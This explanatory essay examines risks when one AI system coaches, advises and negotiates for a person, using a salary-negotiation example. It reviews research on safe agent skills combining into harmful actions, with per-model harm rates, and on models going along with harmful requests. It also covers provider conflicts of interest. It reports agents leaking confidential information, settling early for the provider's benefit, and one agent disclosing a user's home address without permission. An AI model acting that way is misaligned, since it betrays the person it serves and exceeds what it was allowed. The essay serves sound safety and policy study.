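# Risks of combining AI advisor, coach and negotiator roles in one system

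## Advisors, coaches and negotiators in one system

AI assistants now recommend what a person should do, respond to that person's own plans and worries, and deal with others on their behalf. People who want this help from human professionals usually go to different ones, such as a financial adviser, a career coach and a lawyer, who each owe the client slightly different duties. Several companies now sell much of this help as one product. Combining the roles may create risks that none of them has alone.

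### Who proposes and who decides

A role here is a job that a system does for someone, with its own aim and its own expectations about loyalty and confidentiality. Roles are easiest to tell apart by who proposes and who decides, which is how Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) distinguished them for a bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent*. An advisor recommends an action, which the person may accept, change or refuse. A coach responds to or critiques a plan, a feeling or a practice run that the person brings, so that the person can do better. A delegate decides and acts without approval at each step, while the person looks on.

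Most readers will have come across all of these roles. Zhu and colleagues compare the advisor to an ordinary chatbot, which drafts an answer that the user can edit or discard. They compare the coach to the study modes from Google and OpenAI, which push a student to reason first and then comment on the reasoning. Their examples of delegates are products such as ChatGPT Agent. The coding agent Claude Code offers a similar range in a single tool, with one mode that plans, one that asks before each edit and one that edits on its own.

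A negotiator is a system that bargains with another party on someone's behalf. It is often a delegate, meaning that it can act without approval at each step, but it may instead seek approval before every offer. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an agent's independence as a design choice, ranging from pausing before each action to running a whole task unsupervised.

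### The salary example

An employee who will soon negotiate her pay has been talking to an AI coach about work for some weeks. She tells it that she dreads conflict and would accept $80,000 if she had to. Later she asks the same system what salary she should aim for, and it recommends $95,000. Then she asks it to negotiate for her, and it starts bargaining with her employer, who would pay as much as $100,000.

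She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts. Her employer is the counterparty, the person or system on the other side of the negotiation. A third party never appears in the conversation: the provider, the company that builds or runs the system and earns money from it. (Sometimes this is two companies, one that trained the model and one that turned it into a product.)

The $80,000 is her reservation price, the lowest salary she would accept. Any salary between $80,000 and $100,000 is better for both sides than no deal, so they are bargaining over $20,000 a year. An employer who learned her reservation price could offer $81,000 and wait for her to accept. She also confessed that she dreads conflict, and an employer who knew this would have a reason to make the negotiation unpleasant.

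Leaking her minimum is only the most obvious way the system could fail her. It might tell no one and still recommend a lower target because she would accept less. Or it might settle at $84,000, which is above her minimum and avoids an argument, and she would probably be grateful.

Hiding the figure from the negotiator also has risks. A negotiator who does not know her minimum may turn down a final offer of $82,000 that she would have wanted. A human agent would ask for her minimum before starting, so the figure is useful in the negotiation despite the danger of sharing it. Whether the negotiator should receive a figure from a coaching session at all is a question of contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

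### Four ways of combining roles

"One system" can mean four different things, and a product can have some of them without the rest.

The roles may share one model. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the advisor, coach and delegate all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra instructions, and players had access to only one role in each game. Roles that share a model also share its tendencies, though sharing a model does not by itself transfer facts about the employee from one role to another. If the model tends towards sycophancy, agreeing with or pleasing whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, it may flatter her as a coach and concede to her employer as a negotiator.

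The roles may share one memory. Persistent memory is information about a user that a system keeps and reuses in later conversations, and in the salary example it is how the negotiator gets the $80,000 figure. A system can also infer things that the user never typed. Stanford HAI warns that an agent with access to many parts of a person's life can infer financial distress or cognitive decline from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. Roles can share a memory even when they run on different models from different companies. For example, if the employee keeps her coaching notes in her email and connects another company's negotiator to the inbox, the negotiator can read those notes.

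Two agents could run on separate models without sharing memory and still belong to the same company, which gets paid only when a deal closes. This matters even if no information passes between the agents, because the company tunes both and prefers some outcomes to others.

Finally, a provider may let a system that used to only give advice act for the user as well. The employee may notice bad advice about her salary before she acts on it, but if the system emails her employer directly, the email is sent before she can catch a mistake.

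### Products on sale in late 2026

Meta's agent Muse has all four. Meta's September launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes a single agent that suggests ideas unprompted, turns a user's goal into a plan, adjusts a training plan as the user's life changes, and fills in forms and negotiates for the user. The agent runs on one model, Muse Spark, and can act on a detail the user mentioned only once. Its coaching is more limited than a career coach's, but it is still coaching in the sense above because the goals and plans start with the user.

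NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a case that shows how easily an advisor can become a negotiator. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, gave the AI agent Muse access to his inbox to clear out old emails. Muse found that some shirts he had bought were now on sale and suggested asking for a price match. When the shop refused, Muse suggested wording for a one-time exception, which Lindsey used to get $54.11 back. Up to this point the system was an advisor. Lindsey later found that it could make phone calls, and had it cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year. NPR reports that, by Meta's count, people in the US and Canada created more than 10 million Muse agents in the first month and a half.

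Meta has built some protections into Muse. It says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, that a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and that users can tell Muse to forget things. But it is harder to pause for the user's approval before making a concession during a phone call than before making a purchase. Meta also says that it does not share conversations with its ad systems. This matters because Meta is the world's largest behavioural advertising business, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. But Meta can also earn money from Muse without advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a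 summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

The London company Jack & Jill comes closer to the salary example. Its agent Jack coaches job-seekers and advises them on pay, but they negotiate with the employer themselves. The company's page *Meet Jack* lists career coaching, mock interviews with feedback, salary benchmarks and help with pay negotiations. In the page's sample negotiation, an employer offers $128,000, and Jack recommends countering at $148,000 because the employer has already run four rounds of interviews and will not walk away. The candidate asks for that amount and gets it.

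Jill is the same company's agent for employers. Jill searches for candidates among Jack's users and, according to Jack & Jill's *Who is Jill?*, draws on the context Jack has gathered in conversation with them, including their goals and preferences. *Jack & Jill raises $40M* (Dina, 2026) describes the product as two agents that negotiate with each other, though they settle whether to make an introduction, not what the job pays. Dina reports the company's figures: 350,000 people who have talked to Jack, about 12,000 hours of calls in recent months, and 5,000 businesses that have used Jill.

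Candidates pay nothing. Employers pay 10% of the first year's base salary when they hire, so Jack & Jill would earn $8,000 from a hire at $80,000, $9,500 from a hire at $95,000, and nothing if the negotiation collapsed. The company calls Jack "fiduciary to the candidate". A fiduciary has a legal duty to put the principal's interests before its own and to avoid conflicts of interest. The company says that its two agents have no such conflicts and that candidates opt in before it introduces them to anyone. But it owns the agents on both sides and takes its fee from the employer, so the claim needs more evidence than the company's own statements.

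OpenAI's dots, available to paying users since late September, combine advice with action. The Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent that answers questions, lets users sort out their thoughts aloud on voice calls, learns their preferences and ways of thinking, and connects to more than 4,000 apps. When Platformer's Casey Newton tried one, it turned down a radio show's request because of a calendar conflict. The same agent that hears a user think aloud also answers other people, though in this case it did not bargain with them.

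### Measuring what the combination adds

That such products exist does not show that combining the roles does any harm. A bad negotiator is bad whether or not it is also a coach. To separate the two, let A and B be two capabilities, meaning things a system is able to do or has access to, and let R be the rate of one particular harm. The interaction risk I is then

I = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

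In the salary example, the harm is that the employer learns she would accept $80,000. A stands for knowing that figure, and B for being able to write to the employer. The rates below are invented.

| Term | What the system has | Negotiations in which the employer learns the figure |
|---|---|---|
| R(neither) | Neither the figure nor a line to the employer | 2% |
| R(A) | The figure only | 3% |
| R(B) | A line to the employer only | 4% |
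| R(A and B) | Both | 15% |

The first rate is above zero because she may let the figure slip herself, or the employer may guess it. With A alone, the system might put the figure into a draft that she sends without reading closely. With B alone, it might concede so fast that the employer can work out roughly where she would stop. Knowing the figure adds one percentage point to the 2% baseline, and contact with the employer adds two. If the two effects added up, the combined system would leak the figure in 5% of negotiations. It leaks it in 15%, so I is 10 points, which matches the formula (15 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 10). The formula adds R(neither) back because R(A) and R(B) each include the baseline, so subtracting both removes it twice instead of once.

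The interaction risk, I, can be zero even when the product is dangerous. If the negotiator alone leaked in 14% of cases, the combined system's 15% would not be evidence against combining the roles. I can also be negative. For example, a negotiator that knows the user's minimum should be less likely to lose her an offer she would have accepted than one that does not. The same pairing can therefore raise the risk of one harm and lower the risk of another, so a product has no single interaction risk.

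The formula counts a result as "more than the parts would predict" when the combined increase in risk exceeds the sum of the separate increases. Suppose the four rates were 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%. Knowing the figure doubles the risk, the line to the employer triples it, and the two together multiply it by six, which is what multiplying the separate effects would predict. The formula still gives I = 4 points, because adding the separate increases predicts only 8%. Addition is the natural choice if the concern is how many more people get hurt.

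A positive I can mean a new risk or an old one that has grown. A risk is new if the harm never happens with either capability alone but does happen with both. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. The agent could not have done this without both the address and a way to reach the buyer, though one report can't establish how often this happens. An old risk has grown if the combination makes it more frequent or more severe. Recruiters were befriending candidates and billing employers long before AI, and Jack & Jill puts the usual agency fee at 20–30% of salary. If an AI version is worse, it will be because people confide more in it or because it can use that information in more places. If a system grows to ten million users and the rate of harm stays constant, many more people are harmed, but I does not change.

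### Three views

People disagree about how large interaction risk is and whether a rate of harm is the right thing to measure. Some think that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a coach and a negotiator may each pass every test and cause harm only when someone connects them. Others think the roles carry conflicting duties, so a system that is an employee's confidant, advisor and bargaining agent will eventually have to fail her in one of those roles, even if every component works as designed. Still others think one combined assistant serves people better, because it already knows the employee and can act for her, and so will get her more than three separate assistants that each have to start from nothing.

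## The view that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose one team tests the employee's coach and finds that it never tells her employer anything, because it cannot contact the employer. Another team tests the negotiator and finds that it never gives away her minimum, because it does not know what that is. Both systems pass, and both findings are correct. But once the provider connects the two, the finished product can reveal her minimum to her employer, which neither team had any reason to test for.

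People who hold this view doubt that better testing of each role would help, because a coach and a negotiator can each be well built and still cause harm together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such failures often take time to develop, so tests that use single questions and answers will generally miss them. Few people would dispute that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but it is much less clear how often this happens, or whether it happens with coaches and negotiators.

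### The theorem

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, describes the problem in a form that allows a proof. Each capability is a point. In the salary example, let k stand for knowing that the employee would accept $80,000, c for being able to contact her employer, and d for the employer learning the figure. (The last is an outcome more than an ability, but the mathematics treats them alike.)

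Rules connect the points. Each rule has one or more preconditions and a result, and it fires only when the system has all of the preconditions.

A system's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach from those it starts with. Computing it means taking those initial capabilities, applying every rule whose preconditions are in the set, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Someone also has to decide which capabilities are forbidden. A system is safe if its closure contains none of them.

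The theorem is that two systems can each be safe in this sense but unsafe together. The proof uses the three points above, with d forbidden and one added rule, that k and c together produce d.

| System | Starts with | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | k | k | Yes |
| Negotiator | c | c | Yes |
| Both together | k, c | k, c, d | No |

The rule fires when a system has both k and c. The coach has k but not c and the negotiator has c but not k, so the rule fires in neither system alone, but it does fire when they are combined. The theorem is only that such a pair of systems exists, so this one example proves it.

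Safe parts can make an unsafe whole only if some rule requires more than one capability at once. Suppose that every rule had a single precondition. Any capability the combined system could reach would then trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. That starting capability came from the coach or the negotiator, so one of them could have followed the same chain alone. If the chain led to a harmful capability, that part would have failed its own test, so testing the parts separately would be enough. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), where cl means closure and A and B are the two starting sets.

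Real products probably have longer chains. Suppose the coach emails the employee a summary after each session, and she has let another company's negotiator read her inbox and write to her employer. The negotiator can find her minimum in a summary and then disclose it to her employer. The coach can't do anything forbidden alone, and neither could the negotiator when it was tested, because its test inbox had no coaching notes. Nobody decided to give the negotiator her minimum, and because the systems come from different companies, it isn't obvious who was responsible for testing them together.

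In this model, taking capabilities away never makes a safe system unsafe. An engineer could therefore list the smallest unsafe combinations of capabilities, and a product would be unsafe exactly when it contained one of them. Knowing the figure and being able to contact the employer is one such combination, and removing either capability removes that danger. Three capabilities can also form an unsafe combination when every pair of them is harmless, and the number of combinations to check grows very fast as capabilities are added.

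### Limits of the proof

Spera says that the mathematics is old and calls its link to Horn clauses, the logicians' name for rules of this form, "classical". The new part of the paper is a proof that the framework is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a query language that database researchers have studied for decades. In those terms, the theorem is that two sets of facts can together imply something that neither implies alone, which is true of almost any kind of reasoning. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, cite another forerunner of the theorem, from computer security. McCullough showed in 1988 that noninterference, a property that keeps secret activity from affecting what outsiders can see, can fail when someone connects two systems that both have it. This history doesn't make the theorem wrong, but the result is not specific to language models.

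The theorem is also an existence proof, as Wang and colleagues point out. In the formula for interaction risk, if anything reachable counts as happening every time, then R(A and B) is 1 and the other three rates are 0, so I is 1, or 100 percentage points. But a real negotiator that knew the figure might keep it secret in most negotiations, and the theorem gives no way to estimate how many.

Spera illustrates the theory with 900 records of AI agents using tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more things at once, as booking a flight needs both a date and a means of payment. This is evidence that rules with an "and" in them are common in ordinary work, so we can't assume that testing the parts is enough. Nobody would forbid booking a flight, though, and the figure does not measure how many of these rules lead to something forbidden.

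The model also cannot represent a capability that makes a system safer, because adding a capability can only enlarge the closure. If the negotiator gained the ability to ask the employee before disclosing anything, the combined system would still count as unsafe unless someone also rewrote the rule so that disclosure required having the figure, having a line to the employer and not asking first. The closure also leaves out the benefits of combining the roles, such as not losing the final offer of $82,000.

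Spera's company, Minerva CQ, has a patent pending, which gives it an interest in how widely people think the proof applies. The patent has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

### Skills that are harmless alone

Researchers have to run models to find out how often the models join the pieces. Several groups did this in 2026 with agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and tools that give an AI agent new abilities. Users can install many skills at once, and the agent can use all of them in one session.

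Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built 150 cases in a simulated environment. Each case paired a skill that could only look things up with one that could act. They ran nine models on every case, five times under each condition, and counted a trial as harmful only if the environment changed for the worse, not if the model merely described a harmful action.

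With neither skill, the rate of harm was 0%. With the first skill alone it was also 0%, and with the second alone it was 1.4%. With both it was 33.6%. The interaction risk is therefore

I = 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 percentage points

The 33.6% rate came from ordinary requests that did not tell the agent to chain the skills into anything harmful. When the request named both skills and spelled out the sequence, the rate rose only to 35.9%. So models that would chain the skills mostly did so without being told to.

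Part of the gap between 1.4% and 33.6% comes from the scoring. A trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the same target that the first had found, which could hardly happen with one skill missing. In the salary example, a coach that cannot communicate with the employer likewise has a leak rate close to zero by construction. The 33.6% figure is more informative than the gap because it measures how often the combination was harmful in the trials, while the theorem shows only that such harm is possible.

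That frequency is an average over models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Second skill alone | Both skills | Interaction risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 90.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 28.7 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 25.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.2 |
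| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

Combining the skills added no measurable risk for the two Claude models. Newer models are not always safer, since GPT-5.5 did far worse than GPT-5.4. A provider could multiply the interaction risk more than tenfold just by replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. A closure calculation would give the same result for all nine models because they all had the same capabilities.

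Xie and colleagues ran two more experiments that come closer to social roles. In one, a skill that reviews software for safety gave a reassuring report before the agent had an opportunity to install a harmful skill. On average, five models installed the harmful skill in 1.1% of trials without the report and 83.9% with it. With the report, Claude Opus 4.6 installed it least often, at 25.2%, while the other four each did so at least 96.5% of the time. The reviewing skill was arguably never a safe part, since its reassurance led to harmful installations. But something similar could happen if an advisor remarked that an employer seems trustworthy and a negotiator was then more open with that employer than it should be.

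In the other experiment, ten models decided whether to approve 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. They approved 15.7% after reading unrelated text, 27.0% after reading an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% after reading a strongly worded assessment that stopped short of giving permission. More than half of the increase therefore came from relevant background alone, with no second skill involved, so counting the whole increase as interaction risk would be a mistake.

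The wording of the advice also mattered. On the 52 requests that allowed a stricter comparison, an advisor that reported plain findings raised approvals only from 14.6% to 18.4%, while one that gave a stronger assessment raised them to 39.6%. For example, "She would accept $80,000 if she had to" is a plain finding, but a negotiator could take the same fact as permission to settle if it were worded as "$80,000 would be an acceptable outcome." If the result carries over, the wording of the coach's notes could matter a good deal, even when the negotiator is supposed to see them.

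### How common risky pairs are

Xie and colleagues designed their pairs to be risky, so their results can't show how many risky pairs exist outside a laboratory. Wang and colleagues looked for such pairs in ClawHub, a public registry of skills. They downloaded 1,520 skills and used a program to label each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. They also listed ten combinations of capabilities that they considered dangerous. More than half of the skills had one of these combinations on their own. The remaining 651 were individually safe by this standard, and they form 211,575 pairs.

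The program flagged 22.25% of those pairs, but it flagged too readily, sometimes because a skill's documentation mentioned a capability that the skill did not have. When a human reviewer checked a sample of 200 flagged combinations, about 18.2% were real risks, after weighting for how common each combination was (95% confidence interval: 11% to 27%). That is roughly 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600, if the different flags on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together. Without that assumption, the estimated share is at most 6.8%. The 18.2% figure is itself fairly uncertain because there was only one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two AI models before deciding.

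A rate of 4% per pair can still affect many users, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of skills. Someone with ten skills has 45 pairs. If the ten were a random draw from the 651, she would have between one and two risky pairs on average. People don't choose skills at random, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The most common combination, present in 72% of the flagged pairs, joined the ability to read files with the ability to send data out. The coach and the negotiator combine in the same way, since the coach knows something that the negotiator can pass on. This combination was also one of the least likely to be a real risk, and the reviewer confirmed only two of the 20 examples in the sample. In the rest, either a capability was missing or no plausible task would have led from the pair to the harm. The salary example does involve a plausible task, because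 bargaining over pay requires both knowing the employee's minimum and talking to her employer. A figure based on arbitrary pairs of skills may therefore understate the risk for roles that a company combines on purpose.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on risky pairs. Three Claude models given outline descriptions of the capabilities attempted the harmful action in 17 of 81 trials. When given real skills and directly asked to carry out one particular harmful sequence, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4 never did in nine trials each. In a later run, Claude Opus 4.7 usually took the first step but never the second. Six models from other companies completed the sequence at rates ranging from one trial in nine to every trial.

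This looks like more support for the view, but the researchers also ran a control in which they kept the harmful request fixed and changed only which skills those six models had.

| Installed skills | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill only | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

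Compliance was highest with no skills. The risky pair produced no more compliance than an unrelated pair or a single skill, so the cause was the request and the model's willingness to go along with it. The interaction formula still gives a positive result of about 28 percentage points (11 − 12 − 11 + 17 = 5 trials out of 18). Each skill alone made the models much less compliant, but the two together reduced compliance hardly any further, and the formula counts the shortfall from the sum of the two separate reductions as interaction. Reporting only the 28 points would mislead readers, so it is better to publish all four rates.

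The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues asked outright for something harmful, as if the employee had told her negotiator to reveal her minimum. Whether the negotiator obeys has little to do with whether it also coached her. Xie and colleagues gave the agent an ordinary task and left it to connect the skills itself, as if she had said "use what you know about me and get this settled". That is closer to how people use an assistant, and the combination did matter there, at least for most of the models.

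### From skills to social roles

Someone could accept all of these results and still object that they have little to do with advice, coaching or negotiation, because they come from security tests of tools. Looking something up or changing a setting is different from hearing confidences or bargaining with someone. Xie and colleagues also assume an attacker who sets up or exploits the combination, whereas most people who talk to a career coach have no attacker.

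The objection is partly right, but it is weakest in claiming that failure requires an attacker. A negotiation always has a counterparty, in this case an employer who has a reason to want the employee's minimum and can ask the negotiator for it without hacking anything. Failures can also happen without anyone intending them. Reid and colleagues list six ways in which agents run by a single organisation can fail together, mostly through error. One agent may misread or lose part of what another passes on, so that "would accept $80,000 if she had to" reaches the negotiator as "wants $80,000". An agent may mention the figure because it wrongly assumes the employer has already seen it. Agents built on similar models may make the same errors, so an advisor asked to check the negotiator's offer could approve a mistake it would have made itself. These are reasoned predictions, and nobody has measured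 how often such failures happen between a coach and a negotiator.

The objection is stronger where people are involved, because none of the skill experiments included a person who confided in the system, took its advice or grew fond of it. An employee who reads every message before it goes out might catch the leak, or she might cause it by pasting her coaching notes into the negotiator's instructions. We can't tell from the experiments which is more common.

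The type of product also matters. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of systems with several agents, excludes systems in which all the steps happen inside one agent, so it applies better to Jack and Jill than to Muse. The skill experiments are closer to Muse because they gave one agent several abilities, but each skill is still a separate package that someone can test alone. If a single model coaches, advises and negotiates with the same memory, it may never have had separate parts to test, and a tester would have to create them by switching off the memory or the contact with the employer.

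Even within security, few researchers have measured how interaction between agents changes risk. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, a comparison with a single agent would have shown whether the problem already existed or had grown, but only six included that comparison. In 36, the researchers could have kept the system intact and varied the connection between the agents, and 12 did so. Yang and colleagues also warn that interaction can lower risk as well as raise it. Very little research therefore supports either a company's claim that its combined assistant is safe because each role passed its tests or a critic's claim that the combination must be worse.

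The leak of a particular fact carries over best, because it has the same structure as the skill pairs, there is a clear test for success, and someone on the other side wants it to happen. It is reasonable to expect that some models will combine a coach's knowledge with a negotiator's access to the other side without being asked, and that others almost never will. There is no good reason to expect the same 32 points of interaction risk, because that number depends on the cases, the scoring and the choice of models.

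The subtler failures, such as a lowered target or an easy settlement at $84,000, fit the structural view much less well. Spera's method requires first forbidding a point, and there is no obvious one here. Recommending a salary is the advisor's job, and good negotiators routinely settle above a client's minimum. Whether $84,000 was a failure depends on what the system owed her, which a list of its capabilities does not show.

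## The view that the roles carry conflicting duties

The employee may have a complaint even if the system leaks nothing, sends every message to the right person and settles at $84,000. As a coach, it heard her fears; as an advisor, it judged what she could ask for; and as a negotiator, it bargained for her. She had different reasons to rely on it in each role.

People who think these roles carry conflicting duties draw on the law and ethics of human professions, where the problem is old. Their argument is easier to check because mediators, doctors and bankers have combined roles that critics wanted to keep apart, and researchers have studied the results.

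### What each role owes

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain how agency law, the body of rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, might apply to software. A human agent who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control becomes a fiduciary and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. In one of their examples, you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. If the agent bills you $10,000 and keeps the difference, the agent has breached that duty, even though you paid what you expected.

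The duty of loyalty is broad because no principal can write down every instruction in advance. The employee could forbid her negotiator to reveal her minimum, but she would hardly think to forbid it to settle above that minimum. Even without that instruction, the negotiator breaches its duty if it settles at $84,000 because someone else gains from a quick deal, but not if that was the best it could do for her.

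The legal definition fits the negotiator best. A coach who talks only to the employee does not act on her behalf with anyone else, so the coach's duties to her come from professional ethics and her reasonable expectations. She would expect a coach to encourage her to speak openly, keep what she says confidential, and help her reach the point where she no longer needs a coach. She would expect an advisor to give impartial judgement, including unwelcome news and recommendations that earn the advisor nothing. But her negotiator should take her side, hide the minimum she would accept, and press the employer for more than it first wanted to pay.

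These duties differ, but they conflict only when doing one job well means doing another worse. A good employment lawyer may calm a client down, advise her on an offer and then bargain for her without any conflict. But suppose that after a week of bargaining the employer makes a final offer of $88,000, and the employee asks the system whether she should take it. Impartial advice might include the fact that her negotiator conceded too early, but the system was her negotiator, so it would have to criticise its own work. It has also spent the week insisting to her employer that anything below $95,000 would be unfair, which makes it harder for the system to tell her calmly what the job is worth. An advisor who had taken no part in the bargaining would have neither difficulty.

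### Four conflicts over one salary

Lawyers most often discuss the conflict between the user and the provider. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because its provider has an arrangement with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction, and the user may never learn about the lower price.

In the salary example, the provider's interest could affect when the negotiator stops. Suppose the provider collects 10% of the first year's salary if a deal closes, the rate Jack & Jill charges for a hire, and nothing otherwise. The employer has offered $84,000. The negotiator can accept or hold out for $95,000. If it holds out, the employer agrees with probability p, and otherwise the negotiation ends without a deal.

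For the employee, no deal is worth the same as a salary of $80,000, because that is what a reservation price means. On average, she gains from holding out if

95,000p + 80,000(1 − p) > 84,000

which is true whenever p is above about 27%. The provider earns $8,400 if the negotiator accepts, $9,500 if holding out works and nothing if it fails. The provider gains from holding out only if

9,500p > 8,400

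which requires p to be above about 88%. Anywhere between 27% and 88%, she does better on average if the negotiator holds out and the provider does better if it settles. A percentage fee gives both of them a reason to want a higher salary, but the provider would be risking $8,400 to gain $1,100, while she would be risking the equivalent of $4,000 to gain $11,000. The calculation counts only one year's pay and assumes that neither side minds risk. Since she dreads conflict, she might prefer the certain $84,000, but that should be her choice and not a side effect of the fee.

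The user's interests also conflict with the counterparty's. If the employer asks the negotiator whether the user would take $85,000, and she would, a truthful answer gives away her position and a denial is a lie. A human negotiator would decline to answer, and most employers would think no worse of the negotiator for it. But a system that also coaches and advises has mostly had to answer the person it is talking to as openly and helpfully as it can. According to Riedl and Desai, AI companies have largely settled on training their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. None of these aims determines whose interests come first when the model is talking to two people who want different things.

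Riedl and Desai would add to the list a duty of loyalty and a duty to tell the employer whom the negotiator represents. In a longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) find that computer scientists' theories of agents still lack duties of loyalty and rules about conflicts of interest. Loyalty also has limits, since a principal cannot authorise an agent to break the law.

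Two users can also have conflicting interests. Suppose a colleague competing for the same promotion uses the same product and has told it that $76,000 would be enough. If the system has access to both figures, its duty of loyalty to the employee requires it to warn her that a rival would accept less, but its duty of confidentiality to the colleague requires it to stay silent. A lawyer could turn the colleague away, but a product with millions of users can't easily do that and may be unable to tell that two of them are rivals. If the provider keeps each user's memory separate, the system can't pass on the colleague's figure, but it may still be advising two people to hold out for a raise that only one of them can get.

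The last conflict is between the employee's wish to get this negotiation over with and her wish to be able to ask for a raise without losing sleep. If the negotiator handles everything, she gets her money quickly but is no better at asking next year, when she will need the negotiator again. A coach would probably rehearse the conversation with her and leave the real one to her, which might cost her a few thousand dollars this time. Asking her which she prefers is sensible, but someone who dreads conflict and has a meeting tomorrow will usually choose to avoid the meeting.

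Agency law helps with some of these conflicts more than others. It directly addresses the provider's side deals and makes clear whom the negotiator represents. When two users are rivals, the duty of loyalty mainly implies that the system should not have taken on both. The law does little to settle the choice between getting the employee a quick result and helping them learn, because either could benefit the employee. However, the provider has a stake in that choice, since a user who learns to negotiate may stop paying for a negotiator.

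Some of these conflicts would exist even if the roles were separate. A system that only negotiated would have the same reason to settle early if its provider earned money only from completed deals. But a system that has also coached the user knows the lowest offer she would accept and how much she wants the argument to stop, which makes it easier to settle early without her objecting.

### Self-referral

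Self-referral, on the other hand, requires one party to combine two roles. The term comes from medicine, where it means sending patients for tests to a business the doctor profits from. A doctor who owns no scanner can't do this, and neither can a scanning business that relies on others to send it patients.

An AI advisor that can also act is in the doctor's position. An employee who asks how to handle her pay review could practise and then negotiate herself, ask a colleague what they earn, pay a lawyer, wait six months until her project has finished, or let the system negotiate. If the system can only give advice, its provider has no particular reason to prefer the last option. If the system can also negotiate, and the provider takes a cut of transactions, as Meta plans to do with Muse, the provider earns money only from that option.

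That answer may still be the right one. Muse suggested the price match that it then helped Bob Lindsey get, and he was better off for it. But a user can't easily tell whether a recommendation is best for her or for the provider, because both kinds come with plausible reasons. No one has to intend the bias. A provider that tunes its system to complete more tasks could end up with an advisor that recommends tasks the system can complete.

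### Mediators who may become judges

A mediator helps two people in a dispute reach their own agreement, while an arbitrator decides the dispute for them. In some hearings one person does both, mediating first and then ruling if mediation fails. This resembles the coach who becomes a negotiator, because people may have told the mediator things they would never tell a judge.

*Third-Party Intervention* (McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt, 1987) reports a field experiment that tested the combination at a community mediation centre. The researchers randomly assigned disputants and third parties to one of three arrangements, which differed only in what would happen if the disputants failed to agree.

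| Arrangement | If there is no agreement | How the disputants behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation only | The hearing ends | Least problem solving, most hostile and competitive |
| Mediation, then a different arbitrator | Someone who was not at the mediation decides | In between |
| Mediation, then the same person arbitrates | The mediator decides | Most problem solving, least hostile and competitive |

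This is the reverse of what critics of combined roles would expect. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from calmer people choosing one kind of hearing. The prospect of a binding decision does not seem to explain all of it either, because disputants in the middle row faced that prospect too and behaved less well than those under the combined role. Splitting the roles also had a drawback, because mediators who would hand the case to someone else were less involved throughout the session than mediators in either of the other arrangements.

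Disputants who behave well may still not be candid, though. Someone who may soon need a favourable ruling has a reason to seem cooperative and an equally good reason to hide weaknesses. The result also concerns how the disputants behaved during mediation, not whether an arbitrator later held their confidences against them. For the employee, the closest parallel would be a coach whose notes her employer considers when deciding her pay. She would probably try to make a good impression on that coach, which would defeat the purpose of having one. A system that coaches her and then bargains for her has no power to rule on her case, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit from it.

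### Doctors who own the scanner

The largest body of data on self-referral comes from American doctors. *Medicare* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines MRI and CT scans for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Medicare's payment claims did not show which scans were self-referred, so GAO counted a scan as self-referred if the provider who ordered it also performed it, or had financial ties to the same business as the provider who performed it.

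The most useful comparison follows 2,803 providers, mostly doctors, who began to self-refer patients for MRI scans in 2009 after buying or leasing a scanner or joining a group practice that already self-referred. These providers could already order scans before 2009, so the figures come close to showing what happens when someone who gives advice starts to profit from it.

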